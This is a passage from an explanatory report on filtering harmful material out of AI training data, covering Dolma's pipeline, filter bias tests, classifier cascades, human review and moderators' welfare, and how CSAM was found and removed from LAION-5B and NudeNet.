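The published counts add up to about 3 billion more than the total removed. The whole procedure took 1,030 hours on large rented servers and cost about $11,300. Removing duplicates then left 9.7 billion documents.

Only the first step targets unsafe content, mainly adult sites and spam. The length filter removes 45 times as many documents as that step. The steps listed for web text don't include a toxicity classifier, although the first version of Dolma had two.

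A later step does identify some unsafe material, using a fastText classifier that sorts the documents into 24 topics, including "Adult Content". Its precision for that topic is 89% and its recall is 57.5%, so more than two in five adult pages end up under other topics. Within each topic, the developers discard the 40% of text with the lowest quality scores and repeat the best text up to seven times. They set each topic's share without considering safety, by searching for the mixture with the best predicted results on benchmark tasks such as mathematics, coding and question answering.

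The developers were more careful with personal data in academic PDFs. A prompted model with 12 billion parameters checks the first page of each PDF for sensitive personal details, and a smaller one reads the first 5,000 characters to identify the type of document. Written rules then combine the two results, so that they keep a conference paper that names its authors' employers but remove a bank statement with the same details. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs. For the first Dolma, Ai2 had judged model-based detection of personal data impractical at that scale and searched for patterns such as email addresses instead. The PDF collection is much smaller, with about 156 million documents at that stage.

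### What developers disclose

Ai2 is unusually open about its filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 reports, mostly on models they picked from public leaderboards, and found eight strategies for dealing with harmful text.

| Strategy | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Uses only trusted collections | BERT |
| Document seeding | Picks pages by a signal such as upvoted links on Reddit | GPT-3 |
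| Quality-based | Keeps pages that resemble trusted ones | Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text with high toxicity scores | First Dolma |
| Rule-based | Removes text that matches a word list or other rule | C4 |
| URL blacklist | Blocks listed sites | Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Has people choose sources or check data | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Applies its own policy and reports that it did so | Gemini |

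The first two strategies select text instead of removing it. Developers often combine several strategies. Llama 3 is listed under "safety policy" because its developers detected toxic text without removing it and used the results later in development. Prompted language models are not among the eight strategies, perhaps because most of the reports are from 2024 or earlier.

Developers of early models such as BERT paid little attention to harmful text. After a widely read 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues on the dangers of large language models, several teams documented their filters in detail and released the code or data. More recent reports tend to be vague. The report for Google's Gemma mentions heuristics and classifiers in a short paragraph, with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. Stranisci and Hardmeier attribute the decline in disclosure to a shift of interest towards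 safety measures after pretraining. Commercial secrecy could also explain it, and the survey's evidence isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, taken from an August 2024 crawl. They used software to find people's names and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people, built from Wikidata, that lists each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in their scheme includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the database. The table gives the percentage of those mentions that each filter removed.

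| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| HateBase word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| fastText (used for the first Dolma) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check (used for The Pile) | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
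| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

The rates run from 0.11% to 44.6%. Much of the spread comes from the filters' different aims, since the last two are quality filters, which remove whatever looks unlike a trusted source. The rates also depend on the threshold. The researchers counted a sentence as flagged by Perspective or profanity-check only if it scored 0.8 or above, and a lower cut-off would have raised both rates.

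The filters also differ in which sentences they flag. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, and profanity-check flagged 90% of those. But of the 2,649 sentences that fastText flagged, profanity-check flagged only 35.8%. Among the word lists, Shutterstock's matches mostly sexual terms, while HateBase's matches racist and misogynistic ones. Some of the most common matches look like mistakes. HateBase's top five include "married to" and "of white". Shutterstock's top five include "dick", which is also a man's name, and every sentence in the test names a person.

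Every word list and toxicity classifier removed sentences mentioning a group of women at the highest rate, although the differences for Perspective are tiny. Occupation explains part of this. The Western women whose sentences were removed most often were pornographic actors, who were not among the Western women mentioned most often in the samples. Nobody labelled the sentences by hand, so the test can't distinguish mistaken removals from correct ones.

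The quality filters removed more mentions of men, and they were bad at removing harmful text. The OpenWebText-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the word lists and classifiers had flagged, so the flagged share of the text rose by about a quarter. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the flagged ones. A developer who relies on quality filtering for safety may end up with a slightly more toxic corpus.

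### Cascades

No type of filter is both accurate and light in its use of compute, so developers combine different types. In a cascade, a filter that needs little compute examines every document and passes the suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a cascade for part of its data, with a blocklist followed by a fine-tuned transformer.

Suppose a corpus has one billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 10 million of them (1%) meet the exclusion criterion. A transformer performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a prompted model with 12 billion parameters would need 2 × 12 billion × 1,000 × 1 billion = 2.4 × 10²² operations to read the whole corpus. If each GPU (the chip that runs large models) performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this would take about 16,700 GPU-hours and cost about $50,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

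A three-stage cascade might go like this:

| Stage | Documents read | Documents flagged | Of these, meet the criterion | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. fastText | 1,000 million | 50 million | 8 million | 0 |
| 2. Transformer, 150 million parameters | 50 million | 12 million | 7.2 million | 10 |
| 3. Prompted model, 12 billion parameters | 12 million | 7.5 million | 6.84 million | 200 |

The GPU cost falls to about $630. The first stage runs on ordinary processors and would add tens of dollars for this corpus of about four terabytes, based on the 122 processor-hours per terabyte that *Dolma* reports for a comparable job.

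But the cascade removes only 6.84 million of the 10 million documents it should. Its recall is the product of the stages' recalls, each measured on what the previous stage passed along:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.684

Overall recall can't exceed the first stage's recall, because no factor in the product can exceed 1. Even if the last two stages were perfect, overall recall would be 80%, because fastText never passed on the other 2 million unsafe documents. Later stages can correct the first stage's false positives but can't recover the documents it missed, so the first threshold should be low. Suppose a lower threshold flags 200 million documents and raises the first stage's recall to 97%. If the second stage then passes 20 million of them to the third, the two later stages take 375 GPU-hours, or about $1,125. Overall recall rises to 83%, and the filter correctly removes almost 1.5 million more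 documents for about $500 more.

A test can also leave out the harmful pages that a first stage misses. To build their test set, Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to reduce a million web pages to about 50,000 candidates, then chose pages from these for human labelling. They had first checked this step on about 200 pages found through search engines, and it caught them all. But any harmful page it missed in the million could not enter the test set, so the 79% recall they report for their filter may be too high.

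For a large developer, the computation saved may not justify the loss of recall. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, three times as many as reading it. Running the 12-billion-parameter filter over the whole corpus would therefore take 57% as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter model on it once, but only 1% as much as training a model that uses 400 billion parameters per token.

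### Images, video, code and other languages

Image filters can apply the same addresses and word lists to the page and the caption, but a caption such as "IMG_2041" contains nothing to match, so a classifier has to work from the pixels. For files already known to be illegal, developers use hash matching instead. With video, developers also have to choose how often to check a frame. Checking a ten-minute clip once a second produces 600 images. Checking every ten seconds reduces that to 60, but a two-second scene then has only a one-in-five chance of appearing in a checked frame.

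Code needs different rules because its most common hazards include passwords and access keys left in files. For the first version of Dolma, Ai2 ran a program that detects such secrets and removed every file with a match. Word lists work poorly on code because harmful-sounding words can have ordinary technical meanings. Programmers "kill" processes, and "slave", the most common HateBase match in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, was long a standard term for a secondary database or device.

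Tools built for English run into problems with other languages. Thai is written without spaces between words, so a filter must first work out where each word ends. Turkish forms long words by adding suffixes, so a list of base forms will miss many of them. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish models for legal text, describes a safety filter that avoids this problem by checking web addresses, rather than page text, for adult, explicit or gambling terms. Some teams adapt English pipelines instead. Ai2's *How researchers adapted Dolma for better Thai language models* describes a 47-billion-token Thai corpus that researchers built with a modified version of the Dolma toolkit.

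Figures on how much harmful content English tools miss in other languages are hard to trust. The survey *LLM Harms* (2025) repeats a finding that English-only filtering misses 7% of hateful terms in Arabic and Swahili. An English word list would miss nearly all of them, so the original test must have measured something else. Dolma 3 largely avoids the problem of other languages by including only documents that its classifier identifies as English.

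## What do human reviewers add, and where do they fit?

Every filter in the previous section depends on human judgement, supplied as labelled examples, word lists or written instructions. People write the labelling guide, which turns the exclusion criterion into instructions with examples, and test it on a trial batch. They also label the training data, decide the cases that the classifier can't settle, and audit the filter by reading samples of what it removed and what it kept.

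OpenAI's account of its moderation classifier shows how much work the guide and the audits take. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes regular calibration sessions on ambiguous cases and on items where outside labellers and in-house auditors disagreed. After each session, the team made the guide more specific. The team also found that random audits of the labellers were of little use because harmful items were so rare that the agreement rate was high anyway. For each category, auditors instead checked ten items labellers had marked as harmful, to find false alarms, and ten the model had scored above 0.5, to find harmful items labellers had overlooked.

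### Routing by score

A developer with a classifier and a few reviewers can use two thresholds instead of one. The filter removes everything that scores above the upper threshold, keeps everything below the lower one, and sends the rest to the reviewers. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that YouTube and Spotify do something similar with comments.

Suppose a dataset has a million documents, of which 10,000 meet the exclusion criterion.

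| Classifier score | Documents | Meet the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.80 to 0.94 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.50 to 0.79 | 20,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.20 to 0.49 | 70,000 | 500 |
| Below 0.20 | 900,000 | 200 |

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each document gets through 120 an hour. If reviewers never make mistakes, different thresholds give these results:

| Remove at or above | Keep below | Documents reviewed | Reviewer hours | False positives | Misses |
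|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 25,000 | 208 | 100 | 700 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 20,000 | 167 | 2,100 | 700 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 95,000 | 792 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 5,000 | 42 | 100 | 2,100 |

Compared with the settings in the top row, lowering the upper threshold to 0.80 saves 42 hours of review but removes 2,000 more acceptable documents. That may be acceptable for a web corpus, which has plenty of other documents. Lowering the lower threshold to 0.20 catches 500 more harmful documents but adds 583 hours of review, or 70 minutes for each additional harmful document caught. Raising the lower threshold to 0.80 leaves only a week's work for one person but triples the number of harmful documents missed.

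Real reviewers make mistakes. With the settings in the top row, if they misjudge 5% of the documents, they remove 1,030 acceptable documents and keep 220 harmful ones. That is ten times as many false positives as the automatic removals cause.

The size of the queue is also hard to predict. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), which describes a free review tool that works with OpenAI's CSAM classifier, notes that precision in a test can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. A developer should therefore try the thresholds on a sample of the actual data before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

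### When labellers disagree

A developer can't tell whether a single label is a considered judgement or a misclick. In double labelling, two people label the same item independently, and an adjudicator, usually someone more experienced, settles any disagreement. Labelling every item twice doubles the cost, so a developer may do it only for a sample. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) offers a method for deciding whether to label more items or use more raters per item.

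It is normal for reviewers to disagree on difficult material. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) selected prompts that a strong guardrail model had misclassified. On the 225 that at least two people labelled, their agreement (kappa) was 0.55.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement between labellers. Labellers may have misunderstood the task or done it badly, in which case they need training or closer checks. The policy may be vague and need rewriting. Or labellers may have different values, in which case the developer has to decide whose view counts. Disagreements are usually settled by majority vote, which doesn't separate these causes.

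Researchers trained a small, readable model on each labeller's decisions. The model lists the combinations of features that lead that person to answer "unsafe", and the researchers compared each list with one learned from experts' labels. They tried this on DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated a chatbot's replies in the same 350 conversations. Some raters misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the reply. They marked a reply as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the reply was fine. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't clearly cover either case.

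Some differences followed the raters' backgrounds. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded kindly and then changed the subject, millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. But vagueness is hard to separate from values, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. The small models also predicted only 71–91% of labels, in tests that mostly used labels produced by language models. It would be wise to ask a labeller about an apparent rule before acting on it.

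A developer can also do much of this diagnosis without a model. Careless labellers get easy items wrong and label the same item differently when they see it again. If the criterion is vague, careful labellers agree on the easy items but disagree about a particular kind of content, such as quoted slurs. The developer can then rewrite the criterion and have the same people label those items again. If they now agree, the wording was the problem, but if they still disagree, they probably have different views of the harm.

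*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google checks the raters who label data for its filter on search advertisements. Google regularly tests them on a "golden set" of unambiguous examples and keeps labels only from those who score well. Testing raters on ambiguous examples would penalise them for disagreeing with the company.

At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues used models to look for labelling mistakes. They split their training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. Auditors then read a sample of the items where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, people relabelled all the disputed items.

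### Letting the classifier choose what people label

Labelling random items wastes most of the labellers' time. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so a labeller would have to read about 2,500 prompts to find one. Active learning reduces this waste by using the classifier to select which items people label next.

To test it, Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,000 labelled public examples and used it to score 500,000 items from OpenAI's live traffic. They picked about 2,000 of these for labelling, mixing random items, items with high scores and items with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They added the new labels to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process for three rounds in all. About 40% of the items chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of a random selection. The classifier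 also improved more in every category than one trained on random selections.

Only the random items in the mixture can expose a harmful item with a very low score. Without them, a classifier that has never learned a particular slur would keep selecting examples of the slurs it already detects.

Kumar and colleagues choose items by their similarity to known cases. Their filter looks for advertisements that are offensive only in context, such as one for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone searching for an eight-year-old's graduation dress. They start with advertisements that people have labelled offensive, link them to others with similar images or landing pages, and spread the label along the links. This gives them a larger pool to search for borderline examples, including advertisements that users saw and ones that existing filters had rejected.

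People labelled several thousand of these examples to train a large version of Google's Gemini model. That model then labelled millions more to train the small, fast model that does the filtering. In a live test, the small model reduced offensive pairings of searches and advertisements by more than 80% compared with its predecessor, without increasing false positives. The researchers don't say how much of the improvement came from the selection method and how much from the larger model. Selecting by similarity can find harmful items that the classifier scores as safe, but it is unlikely to find a kind of offence that resembles nothing in the starting set.

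OpenAI and Google built these systems to filter live traffic, but a developer could choose items from a training corpus in the same way.

### Language models as labellers

In Google's system, people label thousands of items and a model labels the rest. How much labelling a developer can leave to a model depends partly on how often the model agrees with people. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators labelled a sample of 3,000 model answers. GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.64. That is slightly higher than the agreement between people in *Paved with True Intents*, but the prompts in that study were unusually difficult. GPT-4o is from 2024, and newer models may do better.

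Models can do better than specialists on some hard cases. Google built a separate rating model to evaluate its advertisement filter and compared the rating model's judgements with those of specialists on borderline examples. When they disagreed, a panel of policy experts sided with the model more often than with the specialists.

Models also tend to be more consistent than people. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that language models agreed with each other more than human annotators did about harmful posts on US elections, and that a majority vote among several models beat single models. But consistent labels can still be wrong, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that replacing people with models on contested subjects such as hate speech can hide useful disagreement.

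Labels also depend on the choice of model and prompt. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label answers about drugs and weapons, any two of them disagreed on 10–20% of the items. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites evidence that small changes to the prompt can change the labels, and that models often miss context in hate speech.

A model that audits a classifier trained on its own labels is likely to approve its own mistakes. GPT-4o labelled the training data for HarmFormer, for example, and both models had trouble with reporting pages. Google tried to keep its rating model from repeating the mistakes of the model that labels the training data by giving it a different architecture. However, both are versions of Gemini, so they may have picked up the same errors in pretraining. Language models can do most of the bulk labelling, but people should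 still write the guide, settle the disputes and audit the results. A model from another developer would be a reasonable second auditor.

### Harm to reviewers

Most research on how this work affects people is about content moderators, who review posts for online platforms and see much the same material as dataset reviewers. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also surveyed and interviewed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers, whose jobs didn't normally involve disturbing content.

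| Measure | International moderators | US moderators | US comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Depression, questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current PTSD, clinical interview | Not done | 5.3% | 0% |
| Current mood disorder, clinical interview | Not done | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression, clinical interview | Not done | 57.9% | 26.9% |

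These figures are worrying, but the US groups are small. The researchers report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this is based on three moderators and nobody in the comparison group. The questionnaires also gave much higher rates of PTSD than the interviews did. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so the study can't show that the work made them ill. The sociologist Milagros Miceli goes further in The Guardian's *‘In the end, you feel blank’* (2026) and says she has yet to see evidence that any moderator escapes psychological harm. About half of the moderators in the study scored below the cut-off for depression, although that doesn't prove they were unharmed.

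The number of hours a day moderators spent on disturbing content did not predict their symptoms. Most spent about four hours or less, possibly because their employers limited exposure, so the study can't show what eight hours would do. Moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture had more symptoms of depression, but in the US sample workplace conditions did not predict symptoms three months later. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also examines systemic causes of moderators' mental health problems, in Africa.

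### Measures that reduce the harm

Altering images seems to help reviewers, at least in the short term. Park and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which greyscale and blurring improved reviewers' emotional responses without reducing their accuracy. Letting reviewers uncover parts of a blurred image as needed reduced distress further. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring part of an image reduced negative feelings by about 26% on average. Nearly all participants could still interpret the image, but they relied mainly on the parts left clear, so a filter that blurs the wrong part could cause mistakes.

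Text is harder to soften because the harm is in its meaning. Park and colleagues built a tool that hides the target of a hateful comment and rephrases the insults, and tested versions of it on 80 people who acted as moderators. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group. Participants who saw softened comments rated them as less severe and said in interviews that the tool helped, but they were no less tired or upset than the control group.

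Breaks have mixed results. Park and colleagues found that pleasant videos reduced negative emotions among people labelling footage of car accidents, but similar pictures had no such effect on people moderating racist, sexist and threatening text. These experiments are short, and *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that few long-term studies of moderators exist. Limits on exposure are sensible, but nobody has established how many hours are safe.

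Sorting items by machine before people see them reduces the number of harmful items they see but increases the number they see per hour. In the routing example, people reading all million documents would see 10,000 harmful ones, or 1.2 an hour. With thresholds of 0.95 and 0.50, they would see only 4,400, but 21 an hour. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.80 would reduce this to 1,400, or about eight an hour, but would lose those 2,000 acceptable documents. A developer could also mix in harmless work. DeepMind did this for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) and let annotators skip tasks. The researchers thought that this had helped but did not test it.

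### Pay and conditions

Developers often leave this work to contractors in countries with low wages. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes outsourced workers who labelled toxic text to make ChatGPT safer. In the United States, people who rate Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic start at $16 or $21 an hour, according to a Guardian report quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). Higher pay may not be enough to protect workers' health. Most of the US moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study earned at least $90,000 a year and most of the international ones earned $30,000 or less, yet similar shares of both groups scored above the cut-offs for PTSD and depression.

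Many data workers have short contracts or no written terms, according to GIZ, and software monitors their keystrokes and errors. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) covers a report accusing the platform Outlier of luring workers with false promises of flexible, well-paid work, then underpaying them, tracking them and passing their data to third parties without consent. Workers may not know whom to complain to. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks who did not know it belonged to Scale AI, a supplier to large technology companies.

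Only two of the eight data-annotation and moderation companies in India that the Guardian spoke to said they provided psychological support. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* reports that Kenya's Data Labelers Association is campaigning for better pay and mental health services, and for an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Those agreements could affect workers' health as well as their bargaining power. Among the international moderators Gauthier and colleagues studied, those who had talked about their job with fewer people had more severe symptoms, though the symptoms could also have made them less willing to talk.

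Poor working conditions can also make the labels worse. Google's raters told The Guardian that their deadlines kept getting tighter. A labeller with only seconds for each item has little reason to stop and report that a rule makes no sense, so errors caused by a vague criterion can look like careless labelling.

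## How is illegal material found and removed?

Most developers can't lawfully hold or look at child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so a reviewer who is unsure about an image can't look again or ask a colleague, as they could with a hateful post. Researchers face the same restriction. An article in the AI Incident Database notes that most US institutions may not view CSAM even to verify a suspected image. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, add that every viewing harms the child in the picture again.

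A developer can't follow most of the ordinary procedure with illegal material, which would mean labelling examples, keeping a test set to measure recall, and passing doubtful cases to a second reader. A few specialised bodies do this work instead, including the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P). They receive reports, verify images and compile lists of digital fingerprints. A developer searches its data with those lists, or with a tool trained on verified cases. It then removes what it finds and also reports it, because deleting a file from a dataset leaves the original online.

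### Hashes, and what they miss

A hash is a short code computed from a file. In hash matching, a developer computes the hash of every file in a dataset and checks it against a list of hashes of known illegal files. Nobody has to open the files, and the specialised bodies can share their lists without sharing the images.

Cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-1, depend on every bit of the file. The MD5 hash of the word "hello" begins 5d41402a, while that of "Hello" begins 8b1a9953. A match almost certainly means the files are identical. But websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, which changes the hash completely even though the picture looks the same to a person.

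A perceptual hash depends on how an image looks. A simplified version shrinks the image to eight squares, measures the brightness of each, and writes 1 if the square is brighter than average and 0 otherwise.

| | Brightness of the eight squares | Average | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 40, 30, 190, 170, 60, 50 | 115 | 11001100 |
| Darker, recompressed copy | 190, 172, 31, 18, 181, 160, 52, 38 | 105 | 11001100 |

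The hash is the same even though every brightness value has changed. Real perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, are much longer and more complex. The software compares two hashes and reports a match if they are close enough. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more false alarms from unrelated pictures with a similar layout.

Neither kind of hash can detect newly made images. ROOST points out that these can't match any existing hash, and that generative AI has produced more of them. Detecting them requires a classifier.

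Abusive images are so rare in web data that even an accurate classifier can flag mostly acceptable ones. Suppose a dataset has 5.8 billion images, 2,000 of them abusive, and a classifier catches 90% of the abusive images but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the acceptable ones. It would flag 1,800 abusive images and about 580,000 acceptable ones, so about one flag in 320 would be correct. The example is invented, but the proportion is close to the one in Amazon's letter, where reviewers confirmed about one flagged item in 250.

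The developer could delete every flagged image, but reporting them all would make the real cases hard to find among the false positives. Someone legally allowed to view the images therefore has to check them before the developer reports them, or the hotline has to sort them.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists sources of tools for detecting CSAM. NCMEC supplies hash lists, including one for AI-generated CSAM. The IWF runs a matching service for small businesses, and YouTube offers hash matching for video. Google's classifier assigns each image or video a priority for review rather than deciding whether it is CSAM, which helps when there are too few reviewers.

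### LAION-5B

The best-documented case of CSAM in training data involves LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with their captions. The non-profit organisation LAION compiled it from Common Crawl, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION distributed the links, not the images, and ran its own filters for illegal content before release, but there was "no guarantee all of them are out," according to a message on its chat server.

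In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, combined four methods to measure the illegal material that filters had missed. Cryptographic hashes and PhotoDNA identified images already on the hotlines' lists. Classifiers and nearest-neighbour search, which finds images with similar numerical descriptions, produced candidates that were on no list.

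The researchers did not view any abuse content, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported the web addresses to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), and C3P confirmed matches where it could. This let a university team investigate material it could not lawfully inspect.

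CKPG Today's *'Slap in the face'* (2023) reports more than 3,200 suspected abusive images. Outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, about one in every 5.8 million links in the dataset. The other 2,200 or so may include false alarms and images that went offline before anyone could check them. The search could also have missed abusive images that were on no list and did not resemble known ones.

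LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone who held a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair with regard to the dataset, because security researchers normally warn the owner of a flawed product first. But telling the hotlines was more urgent, because they can get the images themselves taken down.

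Withdrawing the list did not affect models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire those models and stop distributing them "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

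### The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B

LAION worked with the IWF, C3P and Stanford on a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which it published on 30 August 2024. The cleaning depended on hashes of the linked images that LAION happened to have computed in early 2023 to stop anyone from slipping false images into the dataset. LAION could compare these hashes with its partners' lists and delete the matching links without opening any links or downloading any images.

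| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| **Links removed** | | **2,236** |

The three match counts add up to 2,861, presumably because some links matched more than one list. Thiel's short list matched more links than the two hotlines' 16.2 million hashes combined, which makes sense if his hashes came mostly from his search of this dataset. However, at least 1,400 of his hashes matched nothing, and LAION doesn't explain why. Some websites may have re-encoded their pictures between LAION's hashing and Thiel's.

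LAION says its partners knew of at most 2,236 links to potential CSAM, and that this refutes claims of many thousands. The number of working links was probably lower. LAION estimates that about 1,228 of the links were dead, since hotlines try to get known material taken offline.

However, the original dataset could easily have contained more than 2,236 abusive images. The lists contain only known material, and MD5 and SHA-1 are cryptographic hashes, so even a resized copy of a known image could go undetected. It is accurate to call the cleaned dataset "free of known links", but not "free of CSAM".

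As a precaution against illegal images that were not already known, LAION made two filtered versions of the dataset, "research" and "research-safe". For the research version, it also removed images that scored very high on a classifier for unsafe content and had suspicious words in their text, using keywords recommended by child protection organisations. This removed about 65 million entries, which is 1.1% of the original dataset and roughly 29,000 entries for every known link. For the research-safe version, LAION removed 176 million entries, to exclude most of the pornography as well.

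LAION also deleted 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information. It could confirm only some of the reports but removed all the links, which is a sensible default when each deletion takes so little away from the dataset.

Re-LAION-5B has 5,526,641,167 pairs of links and captions. That is about 300 million fewer than the original, a larger drop than the removals LAION describes, and LAION doesn't explain the difference in its announcement. Researchers must state their affiliation and agree to terms of use before downloading either version. They can use the stored hashes to check that a link still leads to the picture LAION examined, since a website can replace the picture at any time. People with old copies can use the release to clean them.

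LAION's main conclusion from the episode is that classifiers and keyword filters aren't reliable enough on their own at web scale. It recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web obtain hash lists from expert organisations. LAION's original filters had let through images that were already on those lists, which supports the recommendation.

Thiel could examine LAION-5B because anyone could download it, but this also left copies all over the world. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that such a dataset has no central authority that hosts the data and can clean it for everyone.

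### NudeNet

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, which researchers use to train software that detects nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that the centre checked the collection with image matching and manual review, and found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material showing minors. More than 120 of these showed victims whom the authorities had already identified or knew of.

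That is about one image in 1,000, compared with one matching link in 2.6 million for LAION-5B. The comparison is rough because C3P counted a wider range of harmful images and its staff are legally allowed to view them. Still, one would expect a higher rate in a collection chosen for nudity. C3P didn't look for abusive images that were new to it, so it may have missed some.

The NudeNet dataset had been available for download since June 2019. After C3P sent a removal notice, the download site no longer carried the images. C3P found that more than 250 academic works had already cited or used the dataset, or had used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model.

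The researchers who downloaded the images to build safety tools had probably held illegal material without knowing it. C3P recommends that dataset distributors give users a way to report illegal content, and that university ethics boards ask where a project's data comes from. Ethics boards might not think to ask, because downloading a dataset doesn't involve recruiting participants.

### OpenAI's classifier

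Hash lists couldn't have caught new images in either dataset, but developers can train a classifier to detect such images only if they can get examples. In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier that it had trained and tested, with NCMEC's help, on access-controlled data from past cases. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document describing how a model was built, how well it performs and where it falls short. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

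OpenAI also tested the classifier on images uploaded by users and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 with the same number abusive, raising precision from 20% to 38%. Whatever the starting precision, it rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse.

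Reviewers would see fewer false alarms but as many abusive images as before, and the new tool finds no more victims than the old one did. Nobody knows how many abusive uploads both tools missed, so the estimate measures saved effort and is of little use for judging recall. Precision could also be quite different on crawled web data.

Three companies that tried the classifier early published results, but they measured different things:

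- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as CSAM that was new to them.
- At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

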